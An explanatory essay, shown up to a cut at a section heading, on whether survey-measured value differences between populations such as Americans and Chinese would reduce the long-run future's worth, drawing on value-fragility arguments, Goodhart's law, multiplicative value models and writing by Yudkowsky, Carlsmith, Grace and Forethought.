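# How much a measured difference in two populations' values changes the value of the long-run future

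## The question: from survey answers to the worth of a future

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and many people in the American AI industry and in Congress think it matters a great deal which one stays ahead. Some of their reasons are military, and others concern values. If advanced AI lets the people who control it shape the world for a very long time, what they want may determine what the long-run future contains. Surveys find that Americans and Chinese differ in what they want and approve of. It is harder to tell how much those differences would change the worth of the future, and the same question could be asked about any two populations.

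Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that American export controls on chips serve the purpose of "keeping democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". The same essay argues that a country briefly ahead could stay ahead, because AI systems can help to make smarter AI systems. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a contest in which either democracies or authoritarian regimes will "shape the values, rules, and norms of an AI-enabled future". Chris Lehane (2026), who heads global affairs at the rival company OpenAI, asked the leaders of Congress to help put AI to work for "our security and our values". Senator Ted Cruz said in remarks on the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* page that losing the AI race would be "devastating for global values", because the winning nation's values will follow its AI. *Why AI Safety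 Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) states the argument that the more important AI turns out to be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first.

Even within the industry, not everyone agrees. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told CNN that it "does not matter" which country is first in the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*.

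Tomás B. (2025) asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* whether anyone had written down a justification for assuming that the American government's artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be better than the Chinese Communist Party's. AGI here means AI about as capable as people across the board. Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner seemed to Tomás B. to treat the assumption as an axiom. Tomás B. granted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve a great power's national interest. Justifying the assumption also requires specifying for whom the American AGI would be better, and why. The post, a few lines long, appeared in April 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI, and drew 87 comments.

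### Peoples and governments

Much of the discussion addressed a different question. The top-rated reply to Tomás B. set aside which values an AI would carry and preferred American development for other reasons. It cited Chinese censorship, less warning to the world if something went wrong, and fewer checks on anyone who tried to seize power. Another commenter praised Americans for giving to charity and creating Wikipedia, and criticized the Chinese government's treatment of the Uyghurs. A third rightly objected that this compared one country's people with the other country's leaders. Cruz makes the same comparison on the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* page, in a sentence that contrasts "American values" with the values of "regimes".

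The companies are more careful about this than the senator. Amodei calls the researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek smart and curious, and objects to the authoritarian government they answer to. Anthropic likewise directs its concern at the Party and says it has deep respect for the Chinese people. Most of their case would therefore stand even if Americans and Chinese wanted exactly the same things, because a government can repress people whose values match everybody else's.

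If both governments did only what their citizens wanted, and did it equally well, any remaining difference between an American-led and a Chinese-led future would come from the citizens' values. This report is about that difference and leaves aside which government would rule, and how.

The separation is not perfectly clean. Governments run schools and license newspapers, so what a population wants today bears some marks of its rulers.

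### Six links between an answer and a loss

A value gap is a difference, as measured by a survey, in what two populations want or approve of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of parents in population A and 30 percent in population B say thrift is an important quality to teach a child. For that gap to make the long-run future worse, six conditions must hold.

1. The answer reflects a real attitude. Respondents may say what sounds proper, or worry about who is listening, or read a translated word that sits closer to stinginess than to thrift.
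2. The attitude concerns ends and not circumstances. Parents who have lived through shortages may want thrifty children because thrift keeps a household fed. Give them abundance and the reason goes away.
3. It survives reflection. With full information and time to think, people in A might decide that their dislike of waste was a habit they had no wish to keep.
4. It steers what people build. A civilization that took thrift seriously might store its energy for the very distant future where another would spend it early. It might equally admire thrift at the dinner table and leave energy policy to engineers who never give it a thought.
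5. The result scores lower on some yardstick, meaning the set of values by which somebody judges a future. If B cares that good lives take place and does not care when, A's slow-burning future may suit B perfectly well.
6. Bargaining does not repair the loss. If B does care, the two could split the energy and each use its share as it likes. What counts as loss is whatever remains after the best deal they actually reach.

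If any one of these links fails completely, the gap does not reduce the future's value. Most can hold partially, and if each passed on four-fifths of the gap that reached it, about a quarter of the original gap would remain. But this estimate is too optimistic, because not every link shrinks the gap. Reflection could drive apart two populations that give nearly the same answers today. At the fifth link, a tiny difference in values might produce an enormous difference in score, which is the central claim of the pessimistic view. We therefore can't infer the size of the loss from the size of the gap.

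The third link also needs a qualification, because reflection removes a difference only if people reflect before they act. A population that never reflects will act on the values it already has.

The second link depends on the distinction between terminal and instrumental values. People want a terminal value for its own sake, and an instrumental value because it helps them get something else. In the example, thrift is instrumental for the parents who remember shortages, and terminal for somebody who thinks waste is wrong even when nothing will ever run out. Survey questions rarely distinguish the two, so their results can hide disagreement as easily as exaggerate it. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies how good the future could be, gives the example of three theories of what makes a life go well. The first counts only pleasant and unpleasant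 experience, the second adds goods such as knowledge and friendship, and the third counts people getting what they want. Today all three support much the same policies, because money, health and education serve all of them. A civilization that could design new kinds of beings would have to choose between the theories, since it could make beings that live in bliss but have no knowledge or friends. Two populations that both say they want better hospitals may therefore disagree more than their answers suggest.

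In the essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explaining the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a reason to expect instrumental disagreements to fade and terminal ones to last. Somebody with a false belief about what works will make bad predictions and run into trouble, but nothing comparable happens to somebody with unusual ends. A society that saves grain in the wrong way goes hungry and learns. If a society loves saving for its own sake, nothing that happens to it will show that this is a mistake, and on some views of ethics it isn't one.

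### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Measuring how much worse one future is than another requires a unit. Forethought uses a scale on which near-term extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. A future scores *v* if it is as good as a gamble with probability *v* of the best feasible future and 1 − *v* of extinction. For example, a future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction.

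The scale extends below zero. A future scores −1 if a gamble with even odds of that future and the best feasible one is exactly as good as certain extinction, because −1 and 1 average to 0.

Forethought calls a future "near-best" from 0.9 upward and "mostly great" from 0.5 upward, but value does not jump at either threshold. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as moving from 0.9 to 1. The essay grants that some reasonable moral views do not allow quantities of this kind. Many do, including some that judge actions by more than their consequences.

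On this scale, calling a future half as good as it might have been means being indifferent between that future and a coin toss that leads to either human extinction or the best possible future. Many people might say "half as good" of a peaceful, rich and free civilization that lasts for a billion years but lacks something they care about. Plenty of them would still refuse the coin toss, which means they score the civilization above 0.5.

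The same reasoning can express the difference between two futures as the extinction risk worth accepting to get the better one. Suppose that by somebody's values a future shaped by population A scores 0.9 and one shaped by population B scores 0.8. That person should accept an extinction risk *r* of up to about 11 percent to get A's future instead of B's, because the two options are equally good when (1 − *r*) × 0.9 = 0.8. If B's future scored only 0.3, the acceptable risk would be 67 percent. Anyone who says that the other side's values would ruin the future is implicitly saying that a risk about that large is worth accepting to avoid it.

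### Whose yardstick

Each score in the last few paragraphs depends on whose values are used. The best feasible future by one set of values may be a poor one by another, and people with different values already judge the present world very differently. Forethought lists what people with various moral views would consider the great catastrophe of our time. For most religious views, it is that most people follow the wrong faith or none. For environmentalists it is the destruction of species and ecosystems, for socialists it is extreme inequality and alienated work, and for cosmopolitans it is the deaths of millions of children each year from easily preventable diseases.

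Space offers a cleaner case. Some environmentalist views would want most of the reachable universe left alone as a nature preserve. Other views hold that a planet full of flourishing lives is better than the bare rock it replaces, and would see the preserve as an almost total waste. Let population A lean toward the preserve and population B toward settlement, and add an outsider who cares mainly about how well each future would treat people who belong to neither. With invented scores:

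| Yardstick | Future shaped by A | Future shaped by B | A's future minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's values | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| B's values | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| The outsider's values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The value gap between A and B is the same in every row, but whether B's leadership is a loss, a gain or neither depends on the row. The claim "Chinese values would make the future worse" is therefore incomplete until it specifies the standard used to judge the future. Adding the rows together wouldn't show who is right on balance, because the scales aren't defined in a common unit. On each population's scale, 1 is the best feasible future by that population's own values, and nothing in the definition makes a tenth of a point on A's scale equal to a tenth on B's.

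Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, wondered what life would be like for a non-citizen in each future. Most people alive are in the same position. They could judge each future by their own prospects or by their own idea of a good world, and the two judgments may differ. Someone who believes there is a correct morality may prefer to judge by that, but then has to work out which population's values are closer to it, and each population's confidence in its own values doesn't help with that.

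### Two claims that people run together

Arguments that small differences in values will matter enormously usually rely on two claims. The first, value fragility, is that slightly different values, under strong optimization pressure, lead to futures that score very differently. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely people or machines search and rearrange the world to suit a given set of values. The second claim, about reflection, is that people who start out slightly different will arrive at different idealized values, meaning what they would value after gaining full information and thinking well. Carlsmith distinguishes these claims, and either can be true while the other is false.

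Suppose Ana thinks that a blissful life inside a perfect simulation is as good as a real one, and Bo disagrees. Real people are divided over this, and Carlsmith has friends who share Ana's view. Suppose also that, after both reflect, Ana comes to agree with Bo that contact with reality matters. Fragility may still be true even though their values have converged. If a powerful machine held all of their final values except that one, it might fill the galaxies with simulations because they take fewer resources, and both Ana and Bo would consider the result nearly worthless. They therefore have good reason to fear the machine, though not each other.

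Now suppose that they never converge. After long reflection Ana gives music a weight of 0.6 and friendship 0.4, and Bo has the weights the other way round. Let the worth of each good grow with the square root of the resources that go into it, so that four times the resources bring twice the worth. Ana's ideal future then spends about 69 percent of its resources on music and 31 percent on friendship, and Bo's ideal future reverses the shares. Ana scores Bo's ideal future at 0.92. Reflection has left them permanently apart, each would optimize as hard as possible, and the difference costs either of them 8 percent. (The square root is doing some work here. If worth grew in direct proportion to resources, each would spend everything on a single good, and Ana would score Bo's future at 0.67.)

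Both claims must hold for an ordinary difference between two people, or two populations, to become a near-total loss as judged by each other's values. The claims also need different evidence. Whether reflection brings people's values together is partly a question about human psychology, and Carlsmith calls the view that it does a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Fragility concerns what happens to any two similar sets of values when something very powerful pursues one of them to the limit, and agreement among reflective humans would not settle that.

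## The case that small differences in values produce very different futures

The best-known argument for value fragility is about machines. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He expects even a good future to be strange, with a galaxy of beings who look nothing like people today, trade goods nobody can now imagine and enjoy pleasures nobody now would understand. But he fears a powerful mind that has nearly all human values and lacks one.

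A mind could share almost all human values and still build a future that most people would value at close to zero. A mind without boredom would find the single best experience and replay it everywhere it could reach until the end of time. A mind that wanted all the feelings people enjoy, but didn't care whether they were about anything, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when there was no discovery and no friend. A mind with no interest in conscious experience might do the reverse and make real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

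Yudkowsky argues that a machine lacking human boredom would not acquire it just because trying new things is useful. A mind needs to explore only until further searching stops being useful, and after that it does best by repeating what it found. Humans still get bored past that point because evolution gave them a dislike of repetition rather than a calculation about when to stop exploring. The article *complexity of value* makes the same point about freedom. In everyday life, free people tend to be happier, so anyone who wants happiness has a reason to support freedom. But a machine that could build minds to order would get more happiness from a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all.

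### How agreement breaks down under optimization

These examples illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize hard for it. The law has a mild and a severe form, and value fragility requires the severe one.

The mild form of the argument is an ordinary statistical effect: the people with the most of a helpful trait often don't get the best results, because other traits matter too. *New paper* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, points out that a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably be worse at basketball than the best player, who is 6'3". Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) explains why this is common. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. For every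 10 people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. None of the 10 is likely to be exceptionally conscientious as well, but some of the 500 will be, and they end up richer than the 10.

The cleverest people in this model are still rich on average, though. If two measures have a correlation of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on one will on average be two above on the other, which is roughly the top 2 percent. (Lewis gives 0.5 as the R-squared, but it should be the correlation.) If the values of populations A and B were related in this way, the best future by A's values would fall short of B's best but still be very good by B's values.

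Extremal Goodhart is the severe form. Two measures that agree on ordinary options can disagree completely on the most extreme ones, because "optimization pushes you outside the range where the correlation exists", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it. For an ape in a forest, sweetness is a fair guide to nourishment, so it makes sense to look for sweeter fruit. Once chemists can make whatever they like, the sweetest substance they can find may not be food at all, and the ape's experience with fruit would have given no warning of this. *Embedded Agency* stresses that the breakdown may not show at all under weak optimization, then appear abruptly as optimization gets stronger. Its severity depends on the details. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that even a small discrepancy between the measures can turn a positive correlation negative among the top options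 if the discrepancy has heavy enough tails.

To apply this to two populations, we can treat A's values as a measure of B's. The measure may be excellent for the kinds of choices they have already faced. For example, both prefer a hospital to a rubbish dump. But it may be less accurate for choices that neither has faced, such as what to do with a galaxy.

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) shows how two people could mean slightly different things by "happiness" for years without noticing. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask about meaning. Everybody still agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain, and children learn the word from cases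 like those. Two people could therefore give the same answer to 99.9 percent of questions about happiness and discover their disagreement only when asked something like whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

Alexander thinks moral views work the same way, and compares them to the trains around San Francisco. Several lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger can board any of them. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. In ordinary life, every moral system similarly recommends giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. But the systems diverge once a civilization can do anything. Alexander says a utilitarian then ends up covering the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious believer ends up in a giant cube of semiprecious stones, singing songs of praise.

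He chose the trains because they are a more pessimistic comparison than the basketball players. A seven-footer is at least decent at basketball, but a believer would regard a universe of euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination rather than the second-best outcome, which puts it below 0 on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future.

Alexander's examples are partly jokes, and each takes one principle from a moral outlook that contains many and discards the rest. Actual utilitarians shown the rats example often say that this isn't what they meant. Alexander has a similar reaction. He wants to follow the Red Line and the Green Line together, and finds both terminals repugnant. If most people are like him, two populations need not be headed for different terminals. They might both want to stop somewhere else, and the question would then be how far apart their stopping places are.

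### From machines to people

Yudkowsky's argument was about an artificial mind that gets human values slightly wrong. Carlsmith asked what prevents the same argument from applying between two human beings. Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Two sets of values that agree over a limited range of options can come apart when something searches a far larger range.
2. Once they have come apart, the fact that a future is the best possible by one set is no evidence that it is good by the other. The best guess is that it scores about as well as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.
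3. Nothing in these two steps specifies how different the sets must be, or requires either of them to belong to a machine.
4. Any two people differ at least slightly in what they value, and some of those differences may survive reflection.
5. So if one of them gained the power to rearrange the reachable universe and used it to the full, the other should expect to find almost nothing of value in the result.

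Step 3 is the new one. People who make the argument about AI describe the machine's values as similar but not identical to human values, and the values of any two siblings are also similar but not identical. Carlsmith has friends who wouldn't mind a simulated life, and others who would accept the endless replay of one perfect experience. If those values would ruin the future, then by Yudkowsky's standard these friends are as dangerous as the machine.

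Carlsmith agrees that human beings have similar bodies, genes and brains, and learn their morals in similar ways, but says nobody has shown that this is enough to lead them to similar futures. His example is classical and negative utilitarians, who resemble each other far more closely than Americans and Chinese do. They think in similar styles and belong to the same blogging communities. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians, who want the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering, would fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, would empty it, because nobody suffers in an empty universe.

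This shows that very similar people can aim at opposite extremes, but not that each would lose if the other succeeded. A classical utilitarian would see an empty universe as a total waste, but a negative utilitarian would have little objection to a universe of pure bliss, because it contains no suffering. A difference in values can therefore eliminate all of the future's value by one side's standards while barely reducing it by the other's. Step 2 has the same problem, because it assumes that a random arrangement of matter is worthless. A negative utilitarian would be quite content with one as long as nothing in it suffered.

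Carlsmith also imagines the classical utilitarians splitting into factions with slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure. Each faction fills a universe with its own version of "hedonium" (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), hedonium-1 or hedonium-2. He asks whether they would see each other's universes as worthless, and alludes to a remark of Yudkowsky's that if someone mutates an exact specification of happiness, the value of the result "falls off rapidly". The answer depends on what the first faction thinks is wrong with hedonium-2. If they regard it as real pleasure that is 95 percent as good as the best, they score that universe at 0.95. If they believe that it only resembles pleasure and nobody is there to feel it, they score it at 0. The two factions could be equally far apart in either case, by any measure that a survey would pick up.

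In a more mundane version of the problem, which may be the most important one for national populations, many people want good things mainly for themselves, their families and their communities. If Bob wants Bob to flourish and Sally wants Sally to flourish, they are rivals even though the same description fits both. Suppose 80 percent of people in A and 80 percent in B say that their own country's interests should come first. The measured value gap is zero, but each population wants the future to favor its own people. Such loyalties might fade with reflection, or people might satisfy them with a small share of resources and use the rest for something more generous. Carlsmith considers both possibilities and objects to taking either for granted.

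This argument proves too much. If any difference in values is enough to produce a very different future, then nobody should trust anyone else with great power over the future. Nobody should trust their own future self with it either, since a book, a love affair or indigestion might slightly change their values. Carlsmith describes someone who follows this reasoning and concludes, too late to act on it, that their exact self at that exact moment must become dictator.

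He explores this conclusion without endorsing it. He says that it isn't Yudkowsky's view, that the formal case for fragility is far from airtight, and that somebody needs to explain when and why the correlation between similar values breaks down. He also believes that "tons of humans" would produce something much better than paperclips, the standard example of a worthless thing for a machine to fill the universe with. But he insists that anyone who accepts the argument about AI and rejects the one about people has to explain how the two differ.

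He also suggests that much of the horror comes from imagining a single ruler. People have never had identical values, and they have got along partly because nobody was in a position to optimize the galaxies. One reader of the essay went further, arguing that if every newcomer with different values made things worse for those already here, ordinary population growth would be bad for them, and it doesn't seem to be. That is a fair objection to the idea that different values are harmful in themselves. It has less force against the fragility argument, because no one in a growing population of ordinary people can remake the world, so their differences in values have not yet led to very different outcomes. Dividing up power doesn't guarantee a good result either. Carlsmith points out that advanced AI might upset the existing balance, and that a balance among parties who all want worthless things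 would produce a variety of worthless things.

### Many factors multiplied together

Extremal Goodhart applies when something searches very hard for the future that ranks best by slightly wrong values. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay on how hard it is to reach a near-best future, reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion without relying on such a search. They first describe a future that sounds excellent. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They then identify many ways this future could still be badly wrong.

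Their explanation is that the value of a future may be a product of several factors instead of a sum. In a sum, a bad score on one item costs only that item. In a product, it drags down everything else. The essay gives the example of a future full of happy, free people who are all clones of one another. Anyone who thinks variety is essential will rate that future far below the ideal, and adding more happiness will not help much. A single life can work in a similar way. Somebody with money, friends and good health except for severe chronic pain is only one problem away from an excellent life, but may be about as well off as an average person. (About as well off as an average person is a long way above nothing, so this comparison supports only a moderate version of the model.)

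In the simplest form, a future's value is

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

where each of the N factors is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half. Because they are independent, the averages multiply, and the expected value of the future is 2 to the power of −N. With five factors that is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future has to score only 0.034 to be in the top quarter, and just one in a thousand scores above 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat that last figure as the best feasible result in the model. If 0.48 counts as 1, the average future is worth between 6 and 7 percent of the best feasible one.

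If the value of a future is the product of several factors, small shortfalls in each can greatly reduce the total. A future that scores 90 percent on each of ten factors has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If the factors were added instead, its value would be 90 percent.

Two populations could easily differ on factors of this kind, such as how to value population size. Suppose one world has 100 billion lives, each with a welfare of 10, and another has a trillion lives, each with a welfare of 2 (the numbers are invented). On the total view, which adds up welfare, the second world is twice as good. A critical-level view counts only the welfare above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall. With a threshold of 3, the first world's value is 700 billion and the second's is minus one trillion. The second world is therefore better than the first on one view and worse than no world at all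 on the other, although the people in it are equally happy in both calculations.

Digital minds are another example. One population might treat them as software that people own, while the other might give them full rights, including the vote. Anyone who thinks digital minds matter would see the first policy as a catastrophe, perhaps an enormous one, since these minds could greatly outnumber humans. The second policy could soon give digital minds most of the votes, which anyone who believes human values are special might see as the catastrophe. Forethought doubts that there is a safe middle option acceptable on most moral views.

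The weight of suffering relative to happiness could matter just as much. A liberal society might let some suffering continue out of respect for people's autonomy, and if suffering weighs heavily enough, that suffering alone could cancel most of the future's value. Populations might also disagree over whether a billion copies of the best life are better than a billion different lives, or, as in the thrift example, over how soon to use their energy. In many of these cases the inhabitants would be satisfied. People in the small world wouldn't miss the trillion who never existed, and a population that can design its descendants could design them to be content with the world they inherit.

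However, the model is too harsh when applied to two populations, because it treats the factors as random. Two real populations that both try to make a good future will not choose how to treat digital minds at random. If B makes the same choices A would have made on eight factors out of ten, and scores 90 percent by A's values on each of the other two, then A would rate B's future at 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9).

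The result also depends on the assumption that the five factors are independent. If they always rose and fell together, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times the 1/32 for independent factors. Some link between them seems likely, because a society that thinks carefully about suffering will probably think carefully about digital minds as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a toy model. They also say that people won't necessarily miss a narrow target, since they may be aiming at it.

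### From one missing dimension to any small difference

The pessimistic view starts from the claim that a future lacking one dimension of value is ruined, and concludes that any small difference in values would ruin the future. The examples in *Value is Fragile* support only the first claim. Yudkowsky himself writes that "Not every single blow will shatter all value". He claims that more than one possible omission would ruin the future, which is compatible with any number of other differences not ruining it.

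All three of his machines have one value set to zero. Human populations rarely differ like that. They care about the same things to different degrees, and the effect of a difference in degree can be very different from the effect of an omission, even when value is a product. Take Ana again, who gives music a weight of 0.6 and friendship a weight of 0.4. This time, let the worth of a future be the share of resources that goes to music, raised to the power 0.6, times the share that goes to friendship, raised to the power 0.4. If either share is zero, the future is worthless. Ana's ideal is then to spend 60 percent on music and 40 percent on friendship. Somebody else, with different weights, gets to build their own ideal future instead, and Ana scores it:

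| The other person's weight on friendship | Ana's score for their ideal future |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (same as Ana) | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 |

Ana loses 10 percent of the value to somebody who cares half as much about friendship as she does, and all of it to somebody who doesn't care about friendship at all. Both people could loosely be described as having "slightly different values", because everything else about them is the same. The argument from missing dimensions relies on the bottom row to make the third row seem alarming. Katja Grace makes a related complaint in *but exactly how complex and fragile*, noting that the usual examples leave some value out entirely.

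Some people eat the same breakfast for forty years and others can't bear to visit the same town twice, and whole populations presumably also differ a little in their appetite for novelty. A civilization with half the usual appetite would have less variety than its neighbors might like, but it would not replay a single experience forever. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". Americans and Chinese both have all three, so by this test each would be a better neighbor than most aliens.

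The argument from omissions can still apply to small differences if they are small only across familiar options, rather than across all feasible futures. Suppose that A and B score every feasible future within 0.05 of each other, including the strangest ones. Then neither can lose more than 0.1 by letting the other choose, however hard the other optimizes. But nobody has measured agreement over every feasible future. Surveys measure it over familiar options, and populations that agree on those could disagree by any amount about other futures.

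The most worrying disagreements are probably about what counts as an example of something everybody values, and less about how much of it to have. For example, 95 percent of people in both populations might say it is good for people to live happy lives, but people in A believe that a computer simulation of a happy person is a happy person, while people in B believe that the simulation is not conscious. This difference hardly matters today because nobody can make such a simulation. If creating simulated people eventually takes far fewer resources than creating biological ones, A will create almost nothing else, and B will believe that none of the trillions of simulated people are conscious. If simulations take more resources, A will have no reason to prefer them, and B may lose nothing from the disagreement.

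## The case that shared human values matter far more than the differences

Human beings want nearly the same things, compared with all the minds that could exist. People who emphasize this accept that Americans and Chinese answer some survey questions differently, but they think such differences are too small, or of the wrong kind, to make the future much less valuable. They base their case on common biology, how people learn their values, how abundance would affect old quarrels, and people's care for one another.

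### One species, one design

Yudkowsky fears that a machine lacking one human value would ruin the future, but he has also argued that humans don't differ from one another in this way. His *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) bases this argument on how evolution builds complicated traits. A wing or an emotion depends on many genes working together, and evolution has to add them one at a time. If gene B helps only in bodies that already have gene A, natural selection can't do much for B until almost everybody has A. If an adaptation needs six genes and 10 percent of the population carries each of them, only one individual in a million (0.1⁶) would have all six, and its offspring would mostly lose the set because sex shuffles the genes of two parents. An elaborate adaptation therefore spreads to the whole species or never evolves, which is why birds of the same species may differ in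 how smooth their feathers are but all have wings.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to brains. He cites Donald Brown's list of human universals, traits so common that anthropologists don't bother to report them. Nobody would be surprised to learn that a newly discovered tribe tells stories, makes promises, keeps secrets and gets sexually jealous. People in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. Yudkowsky makes one exception, for sex differences, because selection can pull men and women in opposite directions. *On Universality and Uniqueness*, a paper in evolutionary psychology, also holds that human nature can be universal even if individuals differ genetically in tens of thousands of ways.

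If this is right, no human population could lack boredom or sympathy in the way that the machines in *Value is Fragile* do.

Some readers thought that Yudkowsky had overstated the biology. A gene B that helps only carriers of gene A can spread even when just 20 percent of a population carries A, as long as B does no harm in everybody else. Selection then works at a fifth of its full strength, which may be enough. Other genes are useful only while they are rare, so several versions can persist indefinitely. One reader suspected that some personality types persist for this reason. Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* reports that Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, in their book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, dispute part of the claim that humans are psychologically alike. But even they accept that complex new adaptations have probably not had time to appear in the last 50,000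 years. None of these objections suggests that one nation has an emotion that another lacks.

The bigger problem is that shared machinery doesn't determine what people use it for. Any healthy child can learn a language, but some grow up speaking English and others Mandarin. Jealousy may be universal, but rules about who can marry whom vary. When a reader asked whether the unity of humankind extended to ideas, given how many strange groups there are, someone who was apparently Yudkowsky conceded that the principle "does not hold for human artifacts and human memes". (Memes here are ideas that spread from person to person.) Another reader pointed out that what all humans share can't settle a moral dispute between them. If human nature ruled out one side's position, nobody could hold it.

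In *Sex differences in value priorities*, Schwartz and Rubel analyzed how 77,528 people in 70 countries rated the importance of ten basic values. Men gave more weight to values such as power and achievement, and women to values such as benevolence. The differences were small, with a median of 0.15 standard deviations. Sex, the one biological difference that Yudkowsky's argument allows for, typically explained much less of the variation in values than culture did.

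One critic went further and argued that human values already differ as much as values can. Some desires are for a thing's own qualities, and others are only for rank. One rich collector loves an old car for its own sake, while another wants the longest yacht in the harbor, whatever its length. A sufficiently wealthy civilization could give everybody a lovely car, but only one person can have the longest yacht. The critic compared this to two sums that look similar but behave as differently as sums can. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 2, while 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit. By this standard, the car lover has more in common with an intelligent gas cloud that wants something everybody can have than with the yacht owner.

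The critic's argument is clever, but it relies mostly on the memoirs of film celebrities, who may care about rank more than other people do. People can also seek rank in different things. One person can be the best pianist in town and another the best chef, and someone with a second-rate collection of Fabergé eggs can decide that roses matter more. This wouldn't help two countries that both want to be the most powerful in the world. But a difference between populations A and B matters here only if one cares about rank more than the other does, and the critic's examples give no reason to expect that, because they concern individuals within one small social circle.

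### Learning values from examples

Biology may explain why no population lacks a major human value, and the way people learn values is a reason to expect that they get the details roughly right too. Katja Grace's argument for this was originally about machines. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), she compares a machine that lacks boredom to a drawing of a face that lacks a nose. A child who draws a face from memory might forget the nose, but an AI system that has learned from a huge number of photographs almost never does. As evidence, Grace shows eight computer-made faces that she didn't select. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns values from a large number of examples is less likely to.

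The comparison suits human populations even better than it suits machines. Children learn what matters in life from years of watching people, not from a list that might have an item missing. Grace suggests that much of the variation in human values comes from this learning. If so, populations would differ in how much they emphasize particular values, rather than one of them missing a value entirely.

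Grace also says that she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. It is hard to see how a slightly different concept of justice, or a little more weight on satisfaction relative to joy, could ruin a future. The disagreement about whether simulated people are conscious is a better candidate, although it is partly about facts, and many people wouldn't call it slight.

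Her critics reply that an AI system that makes faces is built to produce typical ones. A civilization with enormous power would look for the best future it could find, which is more like looking for the most face-like image possible. Researchers have done something similar with image-recognition systems, by repeatedly changing an image to make part of the system respond more strongly. The result is often noise and fine patterns that mean nothing to a person. So a system can be excellent at recognizing ordinary cats, yet the image it scores as most cat-like may not look like a cat to a person. Similarly, people in B might agree with people in A about every ordinary life and still choose an ideal that A finds grotesque.

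But people don't seem to choose like this. Nobody's deepest wish is to befriend whatever most strongly triggers the part of the brain that recognizes friends. When people notice that one of their principles leads somewhere bizarre, they often give up the principle, as Alexander did when he found both of his train terminals repugnant. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* adds that modern life is already extreme compared with the conditions in which humans evolved, yet moral views have converged a lot. This historical evidence is encouraging, but changes like supermarkets and antibiotics test shared values much less than the power to redesign minds would.

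Another reply to Grace is that whether a difference in values is "small" depends on how distance is measured. Two sets of values that look close to a human may be far apart in a machine's representation of the world. This seems a serious worry about machines, but it has less force between Americans and Chinese, who share concepts such as friend, promise, child and pain. The worry returns when familiar concepts don't settle a question, such as whether a perfect copy of a person is the same person. A reviewer of Grace's earlier essay complained that both sides argued about whether value is fragile without saying which changes to the values they meant, or how those values would shape the future. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered her later essay point by point.

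Grace's argument in that essay about machine values can't settle how much A would lose if B shaped the future. She says that human values are a region rather than a single point. Different people would end up at different places in it even after reflecting, and the same person might end up at different places depending on accidents along the way. If a machine's values fall inside the region, she argues, its future should be no worse on average than one determined by other people. That may be reassuring about machines, but both populations are inside the region by definition, and A's loss depends on how much worse the future gets, by A's standards, as values move across the region. Grace grants that having other people choose could mean "a huge loss of value".

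### When everybody has enough

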